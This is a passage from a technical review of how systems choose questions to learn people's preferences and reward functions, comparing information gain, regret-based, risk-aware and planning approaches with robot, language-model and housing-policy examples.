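In the 2017 method, the program designs the two behaviours by searching over everything the car could physically do, rather than picking them from a library. In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that this method learned the reward function faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't design their own.

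In the dinner example, volume removal leads to a poor question. Suppose the four candidates are equally likely and guests with no preference toss a coin. When the assistant asks "Noodles or rice?", the answer "noodles" removes only the allergic guest, so the question scores 1/4. "Noodles or curry?" scores 1/2, because either answer removes half of the total. The assistant therefore asks about noodles and curry, which raises the dinner's average value by 0.5 points. Asking about noodles and rice would have raised it by 2.

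### Questions that people can answer

The volumes removed by the two answers add up to 1, so the smaller one cannot exceed 1/2. The assistant can reach this maximum by offering the guest two identical plates of noodles. Guests then choose at random, whatever their preferences, so the assistant halves every candidate's probability. This removes half the volume, but when the assistant rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, it gets back the distribution it started with.

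Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that, under a version of the volume removal rule that averages over the possible answers, showing the same behaviour several times is a best possible question, however many options it has. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search is imperfect. The search usually stops at some other pair that is only better than similar pairs, and that pair may be informative.

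A question that splits the candidate objectives in half may still compare two behaviours that people find nearly impossible to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the right one. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

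They replace volume removal with information gain. As with the coin-tossing dinner guests, this measure subtracts the uncertainty that arises because people are unsure of their own answers, so it penalises difficult questions. With a sample of M weight vectors, the system can calculate it as

IG ≈ (1/M) × Σ over answers a, Σ over w of P(a | w) × log₂[M × P(a | w) / Σ over w′ of P(a | w′)].

The fraction compares how likely an answer is under one weight vector with how likely it is on average. If the two behaviours are identical, these probabilities are equal, so the logarithm and the information gain are both 0. The other steps stay the same, and computation grows at the same rate as for volume removal. For the dinner, two plates of noodles now score 0 bits, noodles and curry 0.5 bits, and noodles and rice 0.81 bits, so the assistant asks about noodles and rice.

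Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Information gain learned faster in all four. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Volume removal improved when the simulated users could answer "about equal", because asking about identical behaviours is then no longer a best choice, but it still did worse than information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same ranking on tasks with the same names, so it adds little independent support.

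Fifteen real people also answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot that reached for things among obstacles. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen which question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options in those questions apart. At the end of each simulation, they watched one behaviour learned from each set of answers and preferred the one learned from the information-gain questions.

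An easy and informative question can still be a waste of time, however, if the robot would behave the same way whatever the answer.

### Comparing behaviours by regret

Very different weights can lead to the same behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the driving task and calculated the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over their range, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, because many of the weight vectors produced nearly the same path. Distinguishing between those vectors doesn't affect how the system drives.

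Wilde and colleagues therefore compare behaviours that would be expensive to confuse. They describe objectives by costs, so lower numbers are better. Let P be the best path under weights w_P, and Q the best path under weights w_Q. Taking path P when w_Q is the true objective has a regret of

r(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c*(w_Q),

where c(P, w_Q) is what P costs under w_Q and c*(w_Q) is the lowest possible cost. This is a ratio, unlike the differences in earlier sections, and a value of 1.3 means that the path costs 30% more than necessary. When a task has rewards instead of costs, they use the share of the best possible reward that would be lost. The score of a pair counts the mistake in both directions and weights it by the probabilities of the two objectives:

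score = P(w_P) × P(w_Q) × [r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)].

The method runs as follows:

1. Draw a fixed sample of weight vectors and calculate the best path for each.
2. Find the two vectors with the highest score.
3. Show the person the two paths and ask which is better.
4. Update the probabilities, assuming that the person is right 85% of the time, and return to step 2.
5. After the last question, take the path that is best under the average weights.

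Suppose the dinner guest has a 10% chance of a peanut allergy, with 30% for each of the other three candidates. An allergic guest who gets noodles loses the full value of the meal, and a noodle lover who gets rice loses 40% of it. The two losses add up to 1.4, and multiplying by the two candidates' probabilities gives this pair a score of 0.3 × 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.042. A noodle lover and a curry lover each lose only 20% if mistaken for the other, but each has a 30% chance, so that pair scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036.

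| Comparison | Volume removed | Information gain | Weighted regret | Average improvement in the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles, noodles | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Noodles, curry | 0.5 | 0.60 bits | 0.036 | 0.6 |
| Noodles, rice | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.042 | 0.8 |

With these probabilities, an assistant that chooses its question by information gain asks about noodles and curry, and learns more about the typical guest. If it uses the regret score instead, it asks about noodles and rice, which improves the dinner more.

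The rule is less cautious than its name suggests, because its weighting makes noodles and curry the highest-scoring pair if the chance of an allergy falls below about 9%. Wilde and colleagues also describe an unweighted version for people who never answer wrongly, and an assistant using it would ask about rice for as long as the allergy remained possible. That version is close to the current-solution strategy of Boutilier and colleagues, which also compares a choice with a rival that could turn out to be much better. But Wilde and colleagues use the worst case only to choose questions. They base the final decision on the average weights, while a minimax-regret system would take the path with the smallest maximum regret.

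### What the regret experiments found

Wilde and colleagues tested their rule against the 2019 information-gain rule in three tasks, with 200 simulated users per task and 10 questions per user. They measured the weight error, which depends on the angle between the learned and true weights, and the path error, which is the learned path's extra cost as a fraction of the lowest possible cost.

The first task was the simple driving task from the earlier studies, with four features: heading, position in the lane, speed and distance to another car. Information gain gave better estimates of the weights, but the two methods' paths ended up about equally good. Maximum regret gave better paths between the second and eighth questions, and information gain gave slightly better ones after the last two.

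The second task added driving features such as acceleration and sideways movement. Information gain did better at first but made little progress after the sixth question, and its median path error was still about 0.05 after the tenth. With maximum regret, the median and average path errors were both close to zero by the eighth question.

In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid to varying degrees. This gave 19 unknown weights, one for each area and one for travel time. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. With information gain, the median error reached zero after eight questions, but the average error was still about 0.15. Both methods learned the weights equally badly. Only 5 to 32 distinct routes were worth considering, depending on the start and the goal, so the robot could pick the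 right one while knowing very little about most of the areas.

The regret questions were also easier to answer, although the score has no term for ease. In the simple driving task, the simulated users answered correctly with an average probability of 94%, against 84% with information gain. The figures were 96% and 92% in the larger driving task, and 99% for both methods in the building. Two paths with a large regret between them are easier to tell apart because at least one person would value them very differently.

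These comparisons have two weaknesses. No people took part, and Wilde and colleagues name a user study as future work. The path error is also close to what their own rule tries to reduce. However, the regret method did well even with a somewhat wrong model of how users answer. It assumed a constant error rate, but the simulated users made more mistakes when the options were similar.

A robot usually has to do more than the task it asked about. To test how well the learning carried over, Wilde and colleagues took 40 simulated users and 200 rough estimates of each user's weights, then moved the other car to five new starting positions. The path error in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the new ones. For the weight error, the correlation was only 0.28. In the larger driving task, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

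In the building, neither error predicted anything. Speed and distance to other cars matter on every road, but a preference about one corridor matters only on routes that could use it. A robot that has learned only enough to get from the entrance to the loading bay may know nothing about the corridors to the kitchen. Questions aimed at one decision may not help with the next, as when the kitchen ran out of rice. *APReL* (2021), a software library for choosing comparisons, reflects this difference in purpose. It is meant for learning rewards and includes regret-based selection only as an additional benchmark.

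### Choosing by the value of plausible policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, also use information gain, but they measure information about which plan is best. In their example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two plans make sense, and both collect the cherry and leave the pear, so the robot only needs to ask the person to rate the apple and the corn.

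Their method first draws reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set of policies that might be best. If G(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn, the system then

1. picks the two policies π₁ and π₂ for which it is most uncertain about G(π₁) − G(π₂), and
2. asks the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking questions to find out which policy is best, but rejected this because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If two policies are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the robot picks, but a system designed only to identify the best policy would keep asking about them.

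In one experiment, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips of its movement. After 20 questions, the average regret was 2.4 with the new method, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with questions chosen for their information about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Choosing questions for their information about the reward did no better than choosing at random in these tests because it spread the questions over the whole corridor, including parts that didn't matter for improving the policy.

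The new method's advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a version of the simple driving task, it beat ordinary information gain only narrowly, though it beat the other alternatives, including maximum regret, by more. In a set of standard robot-movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random choice in a few. In the corridor tasks, it needed about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Lindner and colleagues warn that a method built to find a good policy in one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in others.

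This method doesn't single out the worst case either. With the type of reward model used in these experiments, it reduces the variance of the difference between two policies. Both an unlikely disaster and a likely but modest loss can add to that variance.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the worst case. Their robot asks for demonstrations instead of comparisons. It takes the policy that is best under the most probable reward function and, for each state s where it might start, calculates how much that policy could lose under each reward function R drawn from the posterior:

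loss(s, R) = (best possible value from s under R) − (value of the current policy from s under R).

For each state, the robot takes a high percentile of the losses, usually the 95th. Financial analysts call this the value at risk. The robot then asks for a demonstration in the state where this value is highest.

The percentile makes the method less sensitive to far-fetched candidates, but it also means the method can ignore a large loss if its probability is low enough. If the dinner assistant plans to order noodles and the allergy has a probability of 10%, the 95th percentile of the loss is 8 points. If the allergy has a probability of 4%, the percentile drops to the 2 points that a curry lover would lose, and the allergy no longer affects it.

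In simulated grid worlds, this rule reduced the loss faster than asking wherever the right action was most uncertain. In one environment where the robot could start in any state, choosing questions at random took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this rule to bring the worst actual loss close to zero. Brown and colleagues also tried questions in which the person marks the good and bad parts of a path. Each answer gave more information when an information-gain method chose the question, but that method took about 14 minutes to choose one, while the risk-based method took a hundredth of a second.

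More recent work has returned to choosing questions by how much they would reveal about the reward. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this information gain to decide where an expert should start a demonstration. One of their grid worlds contains a jail that nobody can leave. An earlier method started demonstrations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict, so it chose the jail every time. All actions are equally pointless there, so the expert picks among them at random, and those choices reveal nothing about the reward. Using information gain avoided this mistake and led to better policies than random choice in both grid worlds they tested.

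### Comparisons for training language models

Developers of language models use comparisons on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers would benefit from knowing which pairs are worth paying for.

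Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply methods that statisticians developed for designing experiments. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up. If the earlier layers stay fixed, this is the same linear form as in the robot tasks, with the same logistic answer model. Shen and colleagues measure how much a set of comparisons reveals about the final weights by its Fisher information,

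F = Σ over pairs of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ,

where d is the difference between the two responses' lists of features and p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is uncertain. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either of them is. The term d dᵀ is large when the responses differ a lot. Two identical responses have d = 0 and add nothing.

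Their preferred rule, D-optimality, picks the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of F. This minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, so it has the same aim as volume removal without the same flaw.

Entropy sampling, also called uncertainty sampling, is a simpler rule that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as common. It does have the flaw, because it picks the pairs for which p is closest to 1/2, and two copies of the same response would get the top score. Another rule picks the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. It differs from the maximum regret method of Wilde and colleagues, which compares behaviours that different plausible objectives would recommend. The difference rule compares the best and worst responses according to one current estimate, so the estimate usually already gives a confident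 prediction of the answer.

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules from classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results. Learning became even more efficient when people could compare responses to different prompts.

Labellers usually make many comparisons before the model is next updated, and the ten best individual questions are often ten versions of the same question. Bıyık and Sadigh had already encountered this problem with robots. One of their remedies starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two that are most similar to each other, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left. The determinant has a similar effect, because comparisons in a direction that the set already covers increase it less than comparisons in a new direction.

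More careful selection doesn't always produce a better language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested an active strategy with online direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons of its own responses without a separate reward model. The strategy picked prompts by entropy, then filtered the pairs of responses by their difference in reward. It had little or no advantage over random choice. The paper's explanation is that the model's own responses already provided a rich set of comparisons, and that modern models start with so much relevant knowledge that the choice of examples matters less.

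This result covers one strategy and models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that all selection is useless. It also doesn't contradict the findings of Shen and colleagues, who trained reward models. A reward model can become more accurate about responses that the language model would never give, just as a robot can learn about corridors it will never use.

Some recent work therefore checks what happens after the reward model has been trained. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of choosing pairs, including random choice, by testing both the reward model and the resulting language model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has reward models pick the best of eight responses to new prompts and scores their picks. This is closer to measuring behaviour than weights, but the scores come from two other reward models, not from people.

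None of the rules that Shen and colleagues describe is designed to reduce the worst-case loss, and neither is the strategy in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. But Shen and colleagues mention one design, G-optimality, that reduces uncertainty about the scores of particular responses. A developer could apply it to the responses where an error would do the most harm. Shen and colleagues chose D-optimality instead, partly because it doesn't require anyone to identify those responses in advance.

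### Clarifying questions in ordinary language

A language model that acts as an assistant can also ask questions in words. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, mentioned in the first section, uses information gain to choose them. The calculation needs a list of possible readings of the request, a probability for each reading, some possible questions, and a prediction of how someone who meant each reading would answer. The assistant can then score the questions the same way it would score comparisons.

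Open questions can be more useful than comparisons because they have more than two possible answers. If the four dinner guests are equally likely, "What would you most like to eat?" identifies any of them, provided that the guest who likes both peanut dishes says so. The assistant gains 2 bits and the dinner improves by the full 2.5 points, while the best comparison gains 0.81 bits and 2 points. However, the answers can be hard to predict. A robot can calculate how two paths differ, but a language model has to predict what people would say, and the accuracy of its scores depends on those predictions.

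Information gain can also favour questions that don't help the assistant choose a dish. If the guest's taste in drinks is part of the objective and the assistant has no idea about it, asking "Tea or coffee?" gains a full bit, which is more than "Is there anything you can't eat?" gains, although the guest's choice of drink has no effect on which dish to order. The assistant could count only information about which dish is best, but it would then have the problem that Lindner and colleagues describe, and would treat a slightly disappointing dinner like a dangerous one.

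Waiters ask about allergies even though most guests don't have one. With a 1% chance of an allergy, "Is there anything you can't eat?" gains only 0.08 bits of information, while "Noodles or curry?" gains 0.66. The expected value of information ranks the questions the same way with the numbers in the table, where an allergic guest loses 8 points by getting noodles. If the loss were more than 66 points, which seems reasonable for a reaction that puts the guest in hospital, the allergy question would have the higher expected value, even though its information gain would still be 0.08 bits.

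## Planning with a limited number of questions

If the dinner assistant can ask only one question, question Y ("Noodles or plain rice?") is better than question X ("Are the noodles as good as any dish for you?"), both on average and in the worst case. But if the assistant can ask two questions, starting with X is better.

After a yes to X, only u1 and u3 remain, so the assistant can order noodles without any regret and doesn't need the second question. After a no, it asks Y, which separates the curry lover from the allergic guest. Starting with Y also leads to zero regret, but then only the allergic guest gets away with a single question:

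| Guest | Dish ordered | Questions, starting with X | Questions, starting with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (noodles best) | Noodles | 1 | 2 |
| u2 (curry best) | Curry | 2 | 2 |
| u3 (likes both) | Noodles | 1 | 2 |
| u4 (allergic) | Rice | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The worst-case value doesn't reflect this because it includes only the regret that remains right after the answer. A no to X leaves minimax regret at 4, but the next question can tell the two remaining guests apart. Information gain ranks X above Y, which is the better order here, even though it was the worse one when only one question could be asked.

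Starting with X takes fewer questions on average if the probability of an allergy is below 40% and the other three candidates are equally likely. Y is the safer first question if the guest might leave before the second. When all four candidates are equally likely, the guest loses an average of 1 point if the questioning stops after X and half a point if it stops after Y.

### Elicitation as a planning problem

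Boutilier treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the system can't observe the true state directly. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes its decision, which ends the process. The answers may contain errors, and the system uses them to update its belief b, the probabilities it gives to the possible utility functions.

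The best achievable result from a belief b is then

V(b) = max{ max over x of EU(x | b), max over q of [Σ over r of P(r) × V(b_r) − c(q)] },

where b_r is the belief after answer r and c(q) is the cost of question q. (Boutilier also gives later results slightly less weight.) The first option is to decide immediately. The second is to ask q and then continue in the best possible way, which may include more questions. Myopic selection replaces V(b_r) with the value of deciding right after the answer.

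With only X and Y available, the dinner problem is small enough to solve by hand. If each question deducts less than 1 point, the best plan is to ask X, then ask Y if the answer is no. If each question deducts between 1 and 2 points, the assistant should ask only Y, and above 2 points it should ask nothing. A myopic assistant always starts with Y. When each question deducts half a point, planning ahead gives an average of 8.5 points after deductions, while the myopic assistant averages 8.375.

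The difference can be much larger. In one of Boutilier's examples, six of the seven possible outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, worth 0.9 to 1 each, and the other four are worth at most 0.1. The system can choose the seventh outcome, a safe one worth about 0.75, or a gamble that gives two neighbouring outcomes a 50% chance each. A gamble on the pair the user likes is worth about 0.95, but the system doesn't know which of the six pairs that is.

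One truthful answer leaves at least two of the six pairs. Betting on one of those two is worth about 0.73 on average, slightly less than the safe outcome. Since no single answer can change the decision, a myopic system asks nothing and takes the safe outcome. A system that plans ahead can always find the right pair with three questions, if the answers are correct. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the questions subtract at most 0.06 from a gain of 0.2.

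Larger problems are much harder to solve. Standard POMDP methods work with a finite list of states, but a utility function over 20 outcomes is a point in a 20-dimensional space, and a belief is a probability distribution over that space. There are also infinitely many possible questions, because a gamble question can use any probability. Each answer can double the number of pieces needed to describe the belief, so ten answers can produce 1,024.

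Boutilier therefore trained an approximate version of V in advance, using simulated beliefs and questions. For four outcomes, the main stage of training took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer. For 20 outcomes, his figures imply about 38 hours. Choosing a question afterwards took hundredths of a second, but the approximation was so crude that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. He called the results preliminary.

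### Choosing several questions at once

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, drop the probabilities and plan for the worst case. Their system asks K questions, each comparing two options described by 10 or 20 attributes. It assumes a linear utility function whose weights lie in a flat-sided region, and it allows for limited inconsistency in the answers. In the offline version, the system fixes all K questions in advance, which suits paper questionnaires and studies where everyone must answer the same questions. In the online version, it chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

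Choosing each question based on earlier answers can save many questions. Suppose a guest's rating of the noodles is a whole number from 0 to 7, and the assistant can ask only whether the rating is at least a given number. The assistant can always find the rating with three adaptive questions, because each can halve the remaining range. A fixed questionnaire would need all seven possible questions.

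The offline problem under maximin has four nested stages:

max over questions of [min over answers of [max over x of [min over u in U′ of u(x)]]],

where U′ is the candidate set left by the answers. The system first commits to its K questions. An imaginary adversary then gives the least helpful answers, the system makes its recommendation, and the adversary picks the worst utility function that still fits the answers. For regret, the maxima and minima swap places, and the quantity inside is the regret of x under u.

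In the dinner example, suppose the assistant can only ask the guest to compare two dishes. These are the best guarantees for each number of questions:

| Questions | Lowest value guaranteed (maximin) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| Noodles or rice | 8 | 2 |
| Noodles or rice, noodles or curry | 8 | 0 |

The second question has no value under maximin, because no dish is worth more than 8 to an allergic guest. But it removes the remaining regret, because the assistant can now give curry to the guest who loves it.

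### When asking cannot help, and why planning is hard

Vayanos and colleagues prove that under maximin, asking questions cannot improve the worst-case outcome if the possible recommendations form a convex set, meaning that the system can also choose any mixture of them. Suppose the dinner assistant can choose a dish at random, and its candidate set includes every weighted average of the original four utility functions. If it orders noodles and curry with probability 1/11 each and rice with probability 9/11, every guest gets an expected value of 72/11, or about 6.5.

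The candidate set now includes a lukewarm guest who values all three dishes at 72/11. If this is the true guest, truthful answers can never rule them out, and no order can give them more than 72/11. So no number of questions can raise the guarantee. Regret avoids this problem because the lukewarm guest loses nothing whichever dish arrives, so questions that distinguish between the other guests can still be valuable.

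If the system has to choose from a list of separate options, questions can help under either criterion, but planning them is hard. Vayanos and colleagues show that even evaluating a given set of questions is NP-hard when there are only two possible recommendations, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The number of possible questionnaires also grows very quickly. With 25 options there are 300 pairs to compare, and about 1.4 billion billion ways to choose ten of them.

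Their exact method turns the four stages into one large optimisation problem with a separate recommendation for each possible series of answers. If a tie can count as either answer, K questions have 2^K possible series, or 1,024 for ten questions, so the problem grows exponentially with K. To avoid writing out every case, their algorithm starts with a few series of answers and finds the best questions for them. It then searches for a series that would make the result worse, adds it, and repeats, much as Regan and Boutilier's method builds up its list of reward functions and rival policies.

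The order of the questions doesn't matter in a fixed questionnaire, so the algorithm also considers only one ordering of each set. Together, these changes made the calculation about 135 times faster on average. Most of the experiments kept the questions already found for a shorter questionnaire and added one more, rather than fully planning the questionnaire as a whole. This shortcut came within 2.1% of the best result on average.

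The online problem is harder still, because the layers of questions and answers alternate K times. Vayanos and colleagues approximate the solution. After each answer, their system updates the candidate set and chooses the next question as if it were the last. This is myopic selection with a worst-case measure, so with two questions available it would still start the dinner conversation with Y.

### How well it worked

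Vayanos and colleagues tested fixed questionnaires on random problems. They scaled the guaranteed utility so that 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the person's utility function. Their questionnaires reached 0.62 with one question, 0.72 with five and 0.78 with ten, while random questionnaires reached 0.25, 0.44 and 0.56. Finding the questions for their ten-question questionnaire took a little over two hours.

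For online elicitation, they compared their method with random questions and with four published methods, which mainly try to learn the user's weights. In each comparison, 50 simulated users answered the questions. These are the results after ten questions:

| Method | Worst guaranteed utility | Average guaranteed utility | Average true rank of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vayanos and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
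| Random questions | 0.54 | 0.70 | 7.1 |
| Ellipsoidal method | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| Robust method | 0.40 | 0.59 | 7.8 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral method | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5.7 |
| Polyhedral method | 0.25 | 0.64 | 6.7 |

The last column shows where the recommended option stood in the user's own ranking, so lower numbers are better. The new method has a large lead on the guarantee, which it is designed to maximise. The ellipsoidal method had a slightly better actual rank after ten questions, though it was behind from the second question to the ninth. The new method is much more useful for a system that needs to prove its recommendation is good than for one that only needs to make a good recommendation.

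The regret version gave similar results on smaller problems. Its worst guaranteed regret, averaged over different numbers of questions, was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for the ellipsoidal method and 0.72 to 0.83 for the others. Its average true rank was 1.7, compared with 1.95 for the ellipsoidal method.

Changing the criterion also changes the best questions. On one random dataset, questions chosen for maximin led to a guaranteed utility of 0.84 and a worst-case regret of 0.58. Questions chosen for minimax regret led to a guaranteed utility of 0.75 and a worst-case regret of 0.53. Each set did better by its own criterion. The regret questions lowered utility by more (0.09) than they lowered regret (0.05), though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

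### Choosing a housing policy

Vayanos and colleagues developed their method partly for the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which coordinates housing for homeless people in the county. At the time, more than 66,000 people in the area were homeless on a given night, but only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. The agency therefore has to decide who gets permanent housing with support services, who gets short-term help with rent, and who gets services only.

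The existing policy relied on a survey of 34 mostly yes-or-no questions that gave each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. It recommended permanent supportive housing for people who scored 12 or more, short-term help for those who scored 7 or less, and either for those in between. There was too little housing to follow this policy. Black and White people received housing at equal rates, but Black people returned to homelessness about twice as often.

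Policy-makers can say which of two policies they prefer, but they find it very hard to state exactly how much each goal matters. Vayanos and colleagues generated 25 policies as small decision trees and described each by 17 attributes. One was the expected number of people still housed after a year, two measured how easy the policy was to understand, and the other 14 concerned fairness, including the expected results for different racial, age and gender groups. The researchers estimated these results from records of 22,165 adults in 16 regions because nobody had tried the policies.

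With a fixed questionnaire, one well-chosen comparison guaranteed a lower regret than ten random ones did on average. With adaptive questions and consistent answers, the system recommended the best of the 25 policies to every simulated user after seven questions. When the answers contained some errors, the recommended policy was sixth best or better. Seven questions is close to the minimum. At least five are needed, because four yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 16 different recommendations, too few to cover all 25 policies.

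No policy-makers answered these questions, although Vayanos and colleagues planned to ask them later. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both who received housing and how well they did. A regret guarantee doesn't cover errors in the attributes, so the system could find the policy that best fits an official's values and still be wrong about how many people that policy would keep housed.

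### What greedy selection guarantees

Since full planning is so difficult, it would help to know when choosing one question at a time is good enough. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition based on diminishing returns. Let Δ(q | A) be the expected benefit of asking q after the answers A. A problem is adaptive submodular if

Δ(q | A) ≥ Δ(q | A′)

whenever A′ contains all the answers in A and possibly more. In other words, waiting to ask a question never increases its expected benefit. If no question has a negative expected benefit either, then greedy selection with k questions achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best possible plan with k questions. If greedy selection may ask twice as many questions as the best plan, the guarantee rises to about 86%.

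Golovin and Krause prove that the condition holds when the benefit is the total probability of the candidates ruled out, so greedy selection is a near-optimal way to narrow the candidate set. The condition may not hold when the benefit is how much the decision improves. Suppose the dinner guest has a 1% chance of an allergy. Asking Y first improves the average dinner by 0.08 points. After a no to X, the probability of an allergy rises to about 3%, and asking Y improves the average dinner by 0.24 points. In Boutilier's example with seven outcomes, no single question improves the decision on its own, so greedy selection gets none of the available improvement.

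The theorem concerns expected values under known probabilities, so it doesn't cover worst-case regret. Questions also don't always have diminishing returns in reducing worst-case regret. In the original dinner example, asking Y first guarantees a reduction of 2 points, but asking it after a no to X guarantees a reduction of 4. Greedy selection still reaches zero regret in two questions in that example, but neither this theorem nor the work of Vayanos and colleagues shows that it will do nearly as well as the best plan in larger problems.

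When questions have different costs, Golovin and Krause adjust the greedy rule to choose the question with the largest expected benefit per unit of cost. *QUIVER* (2026) uses a similar ratio to divide a budget between questions about preferences and expensive evaluations of possible designs. On harder simulated problems, it had lower regret than fixed strategies that used 347 to 400 preference questions. On an easy problem, all the methods had almost no regret.

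*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) tests an even simpler greedy rule. After each answer, the system ranks the options again and asks for the first missing comparison from the top of the list. In simulations, the rule helped most when there were many options and only a few questions. But when it used the same stopping rule as the strongest competing method, neither method was more accurate while also needing fewer questions.

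### How many questions are enough

Learning a person's weights takes more questions than choosing from a short list. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* proves that with d attributes, estimating the weights to within an error of ε requires a number of comparisons at least proportional to

d × log(1/ε).

K yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^K cases, while the number of clearly different weight vectors grows roughly like (1/ε)^(d−1) for d attributes and an error of ε. For the 17 attributes of the housing policies and an error of 0.01, identifying the weights would take around a hundred answers, whereas seven were enough to choose among 25 policies.

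According to the same paper, an earlier algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to d × log(d/ε), which is close to the minimum. The paper's own method was about as fast in simulations and had 30% less error when the answers were noisy. These results assume a linear utility function. If the function can take any form in which more of an attribute is never worse, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

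In the paper's user study, participants answered about 40 questions on average. They compared the overall results of transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, instead of deciding which patient should get a heart. With a full set of weights, the system could design a new policy instead of choosing from a list. Measured by the participants' combined utility function, the new policy achieved 95% of what was possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

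A system may need fewer questions if only a few attributes matter to the user. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) assumes this and describes a system that finds the important attributes during the conversation. If the user answers enough questions, the system finds their favourite option. If they skip questions or stop early, it returns a compact list of recommendations.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count demonstrations instead of answers. They assume a person has lasting concerns, such as safety and courtesy, that apply to every task alongside its own goal. If the system can design the tasks itself, the number of demonstrations it needs to estimate the rewards for these concerns to within ε is proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. In each state of their artificial task, the person can either stay or move to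 a reference state with a reward of zero. The system adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, so the person's choice reveals whether the unknown reward is above or below a threshold set by that bonus or penalty.

Each demonstration answers such a question for every state at once and halves all the ranges. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each reward to within 0.01. With 1,000 states, however, those seven demonstrations contain nearly 7,000 yes-or-no answers, so the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of the effort involved.

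Usually a system can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The system proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The system keeps its candidates inside an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and acts on the weights at the centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the middle, and the system then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. Candidates very close to the true weights always survive, so the cutting has to stop eventually. The number of mistakes is at most

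2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε).

With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the upper limit is about 1,065 mistakes, so the guarantee is of little practical use. Amin and colleagues also prove that any method can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε), which is far below the upper limit. If the person demonstrates single runs of the task instead of a complete policy, the upper limit is multiplied by roughly 1/ε².

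The system can stay within the limit on mistakes without ever learning the person's objective. If the same task keeps coming back, the system can copy the first demonstration every time and never learn what the person would want in other tasks.

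## Wrong and inconsistent answers

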